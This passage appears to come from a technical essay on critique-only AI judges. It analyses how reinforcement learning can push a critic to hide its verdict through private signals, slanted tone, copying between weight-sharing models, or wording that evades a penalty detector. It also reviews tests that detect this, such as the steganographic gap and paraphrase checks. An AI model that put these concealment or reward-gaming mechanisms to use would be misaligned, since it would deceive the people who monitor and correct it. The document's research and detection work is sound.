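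Now suppose a filter deletes such sentences before the reader receives the critique. The remaining reasons lead the reader to assign a probability of 0.85, for a reward of −0.16. If slanted adjectives would raise the probability to 0.95, the reward would rise to −0.05. That gain of 0.11 is eleven times the largest gain slanting could have produced without the filter.

But the same deletion also increases the reward for giving honest reasons. When the critic could name the winner, describing a well-supported fault also added almost nothing to its reward. After the deletion, the critic can increase its reward by describing faults more precisely, by slanting its descriptions, or both. A developer who deletes verdicts is hoping that honest reasons will prevail, but what the critic learns will depend on what it can produce most easily and what the reader responds to.

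Penalising open statements of the verdict creates more pressure to hide it than deleting them does. Under a penalty, the critic loses reward whenever a detector flags such a statement, so it gains by finding a wording that the detector misses.

What the critic can learn also depends on whether the reader changes during training.

| | Frozen reader | Reader trained together with the critic |
|---|---|---|
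| Open statements allowed | The critic names the winner, and hiding gains almost nothing. | The critic probably names the winner, though other signals may develop before it does so reliably. |
| Open statements deleted or penalised | The critic gives better reasons, or uses slant that the reader already responds to. | The critic can do either of these, or develop a signal that only this reader understands. |

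A critic and reader trained together can develop a private signal by accident. Suppose the critic happens to discuss the winner first in 55% of its critiques. The reader picks up this tendency and begins to favour whichever response the critique discusses first. The critic then gets slightly more reward when it puts the winner first, so it does so more often, and the reader relies more on the order. This cycle doesn't start with a frozen reader, because a frozen reader can't learn the critic's habit.

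There is still some pressure in the top row of the table, because GRPO divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group. If every critique in a group names the winner and the rewards differ by only a thousandth, the division can enlarge those differences to the usual size. The critic would then keep learning from trivial features of its text, such as whether it named the winner once or twice.

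### Signals that only one reader understands

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case of a private signal in image classification. A selector network chose one pixel from a picture of a handwritten digit, and a second network, trained together with the selector, identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel shows almost nothing about a digit's shape. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

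Jethani and colleagues gave the same selections to an independent network that had learned to recognise digits from random sets of pixels. It was 11.4% accurate, about the same as guessing among ten digits. They also proved that the training objective favours this outcome. When training penalises selecting more features, the best solution selects at most one, provided that the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels. Rewarding brevity therefore pushes such a pair towards a code. When the label is uncertain, the selector can use different combinations of features to pass on different probabilities.

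Training the second network separately, on random sets of pixels, removed most of the problem. The selector then learned to choose pixels that helped this network. The second network was right 93.8% of the time on these selections, and the independent network 86.7%. Part of the remaining 7-point gap may exist because the selector exploited quirks of the second network. On chest X-rays, one jointly trained system was right 75.0% of the time with its own second network and 54.0% with an independent one, which is close to chance for two diagnoses. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four systems, and the separately trained one came first almost every time.

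Joint training also led selectors to omit features that decide which other features matter. In some artificial data, the sign of one variable determined which group of other variables set the label. Jointly trained selectors included that variable in only 24–62% of cases, depending on the method and dataset, whereas the separately trained system always included it. The second network didn't need the variable because the selected group already revealed its sign.

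A critic could leave out a deciding consideration in the same way. Suppose it has learned that accuracy decides requests for facts and warmth decides requests for condolence letters. It might discuss only accuracy for the first and only warmth for the second, without mentioning what the user asked for. A reader trained with this critic could do well, but a person reading the critique wouldn't know why warmth had outweighed an error of fact.

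These systems were small networks that chose pixels or words. A language model and its reader both know ordinary English when training begins, so a plain statement or reason is much easier to find than an arbitrary code. The results are good evidence that joint training permits private signals, but weak evidence of how often a critic and reader would develop them.

### Slant that any reader can follow

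The closest experiment with a large language model is a loan task in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study using Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The task has the same structure as a critique-only judge in which one model both writes and reads the critique. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A frozen copy of Gemini penalised any reference to nationality in the rewrite.

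Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the decision also trained the rewriting step. The model scored higher than was possible without using nationality, although it almost never triggered the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality in each application and kept the same decision as the correct one. The score dropped sharply, which shows that nationality was affecting the decisions. The rewrites described the same finances more doubtfully for some applicants than for others, without mentioning nationality as a reason.

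Farquhar and colleagues also tested the setup in the frozen column of the table, rewarding each rewrite according to the decision a frozen model would make from it. The model still learned to convey nationality through the tone of the text. In ordinary training, it first found a method that needed little coordination between the two steps, and later a more effective one that did need coordination. A frozen reader therefore prevents private signals, but the critic can still exploit how any reader responds to tone.

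In one run, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the penalty by mistake, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality, but it still concealed it. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training, so during training it explored other ways to pass on the information. Concealment can therefore come from an existing habit as well as from a penalty. A critic whose earlier training made it diplomatic might slant its critiques even when it is free to name the winner.

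More direct evidence about penalties comes from a 2025 finding that models trained under penalties on their reasoning text can learn substitute wording. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) builds on this finding.

The loan task exaggerates the incentive to hide information, because the hidden information could raise accuracy by up to 30 points. It also differs from judging because the model was supposed to ignore nationality, whereas a critique is supposed to support its verdict. The closest parallel in judging is a bias in the training labels. If the annotators tended to prefer longer responses, the critic gets more reward when it leads the reader towards the longer one. It could do that by praising the longer response more warmly, without mentioning length.

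Farquhar and colleagues prevented the effect by training the rewriting step only on an assessment of the rewriting itself, not on the reward for the decision. Changing the nationality then made little difference, and the score fell to the best possible without using nationality. A developer could train a critic the same way, by grading each critique's content and ignoring whether the reader got the verdict right. The critic would then have no incentive to steer the reader, but it would also lose the incentive to be clear, and it could still learn to write critiques that merely look good to the grader.

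### Copying between a judge and its checker

Sharing weights between two steps can raise the reward without any hidden message. Liu and colleagues trained judges that wrote an explanation and then answered YES or NO to whether a response met each criterion on a list. They used no human labels. Instead, a copy of the judge checked its reasoning and supplied the reward, and they updated the copy to match the judge after each training step.

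In the first version, the checker also answered YES or NO for each criterion, according to whether the judge had assessed it correctly. The reward was the share of YES answers. In the second version, the checker gave the whole assessment a score from 0 to 4. The table shows how the two versions changed between training steps 10 and 100, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Checker's output | Judge's share of YES answers | Reward | Accuracy |
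|---|---|---|---|
| YES or NO for each criterion | .730 → .791 | .465 → .698 | .729 → .730 |
| One score from 0 to 4 | .707 → .695 | .484 → .656 | .724 → .787 |

With the shared format, training that made the judge more likely to write YES also made its copy more likely to write YES, so the reward rose by half while accuracy stayed the same. With the separate score, reward and accuracy rose together. The accuracy figures come from 100 prompts with about 250 criteria, so each has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The difference between the two versions is clearest in the reward, which rose more with the shared format.

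This is copying between outputs, not a secret code. YES kept its ordinary meaning, and the checker saw the response as well as the judge's reasoning. A critique-only judge trained on reference verdicts has some protection that Liu and colleagues' system lacked, because drifting towards "A" in general would lower its reward on every pair where B is better. Where the critic and reader share weights, giving their outputs different formats is still an easy precaution.

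Freezing the checker prevents this copying, but in Liu and colleagues' tests it also removed most of the benefit. In a separate comparison on the same prompts, the untrained judge was right on 60.8% of criteria. Accuracy peaked at 62.7% when they trained the judge with a frozen checker, while the checkpoint they selected from training with an updated checker reached 73.7%. Accuracy peaked at 73.1% with a separate, larger checker from the same Qwen model family, which they never updated, but the resulting judge did worse than the untrained one on medical questions.

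Late in training, the judge's accuracy on hard criteria kept rising, but its accuracy on the full lists for the same prompts fell from 95.3% to 89.7%. By then, the updated checker's scores had also become less accurate. Liu and colleagues detected the checker's decline only because they compared its scores with a small set of human-verified labels.

They also had to reject any judge output that contained the markers surrounding the checker's score. Otherwise, the judge could have written a high score into the text that the checker read. A reader whose only input is the critique has the same weakness, since a critic can include a sentence telling the reader which letter to output.

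### Comparing the intended reader with an outsider

A private signal helps only a reader that understands it, so a developer can look for one by giving the critiques to another reader and comparing how much they help each reader. Anwar and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called the steganographic gap, named after steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. For a critique-only judge, the measure works as follows.

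gain = accuracy with the critique − accuracy without it

gap = intended reader's gain − outside reader's gain

Subtracting each reader's accuracy without the critique matters when the readers also see the request, because a more capable reader might guess better from the request alone. The normalised gap is the gap divided by the intended reader's gain, which is the fraction of that gain the outsider doesn't get. Suppose both readers are right 50% of the time without the critique. With it, the intended reader is right 85% of the time and the outsider 70%. The gains are 35 and 20 points, so the gap is 15 points and the normalised gap is 0.43.

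Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on reasoning text that they had made harder for outsiders to understand. The normalised gap was near zero when the two readers could decode the text equally well, and it approached 1 as the outsider's disadvantage grew. Giving the outsider more computation to reason about the text reduced the gap. Because the researchers created the concealment themselves, these results show that the measure responds to hidden information, but they do not show that ordinary training produces it.

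The measure suits verdicts well because it depends on how useful a signal is, not on how much information it contains. Anwar and colleagues note that a single bit can produce a large gap if it matters to the decision.

In their own version of the loan task, Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model until its decisions were about 90% accurate, far above the 70% it could have reached from income and expenses alone. When they tested an untrained copy on the same summaries, it and the trained model were both right 88% of the time. The gap wasn't positive, because the slant in the summaries was plain to any capable reader, so Anwar and colleagues don't classify the slant as steganography. In a critique-only judge it would still be verdict leakage, which the measure would miss, since the tone would point to a winner that the stated reasons didn't support.

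The question the readers are asked also matters. When Anwar and colleagues asked both models to name the applicant's nationality instead of the decision, the summaries didn't help either model, although nationality had shaped the tone. Similarly, a developer who suspects that a judge prefers longer responses might ask an outside reader to tell from the critique which response was longer. Length may have decided the verdict even if the reader can't tell.

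A positive gap can also arise when the critique hides nothing. A weak outsider may fail to follow a difficult but honest critique, so Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several outsiders of different ability. Poor prompts can also make an outsider perform below its ability. An intended reader that deliberately performed badly during the test would make the gap look smaller than it is.

The outsider also must not be trained on this critic's critiques. Jethani and colleagues warn that a network retrained on a selector's choices can learn the selector's code. If the outsider did the same, the test would find no gap. Models from the critic's own family may share its habits, so an unrelated model is safer. In a transfer test by Viteri and colleagues, other models used Llama's reasoning, which is encouraging on this point, but a slanted text would also pass that test.

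### Changing the critique or the responses

The other tests change something and run part of the system again. The table shows which kinds of leakage or misleading critique each test should expose. The entries follow from how the tests work, not from experiments on critique-only judges.

| What gives the verdict away | Unrelated reader | Paraphrased critique | Stated faults fixed in the response | Claims checked against the responses |
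|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private signal in the wording | Yes | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Private signal in the order of points | Yes | Only if the order changes | Sometimes | No |
| Slanted tone | No | Only if the new version is neutral | Sometimes | Partly |
| True faults chosen to fit the verdict | No | No | Usually | No |
| Invented fault | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In the paraphrase test, another model rewrites the critique with the same meaning, and the developer runs the reader on both versions. If the verdict changes, something in the original wording may have determined it. The test can miss a verdict signaled by tone or by the order of points, because a faithful paraphrase of "clumsy" is still unflattering and most paraphrases keep the original order. It can also raise a false alarm if the paraphrase drops a real reason.

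Anthropic uses a more elaborate form of this test to look for encoded reasoning in its models. It trains one copy of a base model on the original reasoning and another on paraphrased reasoning, then compares their performance. If the first copy does better, the original wording may have contained something useful that the paraphrase removed. In April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that they knew of no other leading laboratory that had published such checks. They object that the test could miss encoded reasoning, because the paraphrase may preserve the hidden signal or the base model may not learn to use it.

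Deleting a fault from the critique tests only the reader. To learn whether the critic relied on the fault, the developer has to repair it in the response and have the critic write a new critique. In the advertising case, the developer would add the product's name to response A. A critic that had marked A down for the omission should then drop that complaint and write a more favorable critique of A. If it finds a new complaint of similar weight after each repair, the stated faults were probably pretexts. DECERT made similar edits to responses and found that training made critiques more likely to change when the responses did, but it didn't test for substitute complaints.

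An unchanged verdict after one repair proves little, because Response A also used hashtags and broke the 100-character limit, and either fault might justify choosing B. Testing every combination of three faults takes eight versions of the response, including the original. That number doubles with each additional fault, so this test is practical only for a sample of pairs.

The loan study edited the suspected hidden cause instead of a stated reason. A similar test for judges could be to pad a response and see whether the verdict changes. This is the most direct way to show that an unmentioned feature affects the verdict, but it finds only causes that somebody thought to vary.

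Swapping the order of the responses and running the critic again tests whether position is one such cause. If the faults move from one response to the other, the critic was reacting to position. The swap also helps to interpret habits in the text, such as a tendency to discuss the eventual winner first. If the critic starts with whichever response it saw first, the swap will change which one it discusses first. If it starts with the winner, the same response will still come first, and the order of discussion reveals the verdict. The swap doesn't test for a preference for length, because the longer response is the same one in both orders.

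Checking each claim against the responses, as DECERT does in its soundness score, catches invented faults and marks vague praise as unsupported. But a critique whose claims are all true can still signal the verdict through the choice, order or phrasing of those claims.

A developer who finds leakage with one of these tests may want to add the test to the critic's reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn against this kind of step, because a capable model trained against a monitor can learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. Anwar and colleagues left the writer of the reasoning unchanged and trained a separate paraphraser to make the text as useful to an outsider as to the intended reader. This nearly closed the gap in usefulness between the two readers on a simple task. A critique-only judge could include such a paraphraser between the critic and the reader. The paraphraser would translate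 a private signal into words that an auditor could understand, but those words might only state the verdict, such as "B is better".
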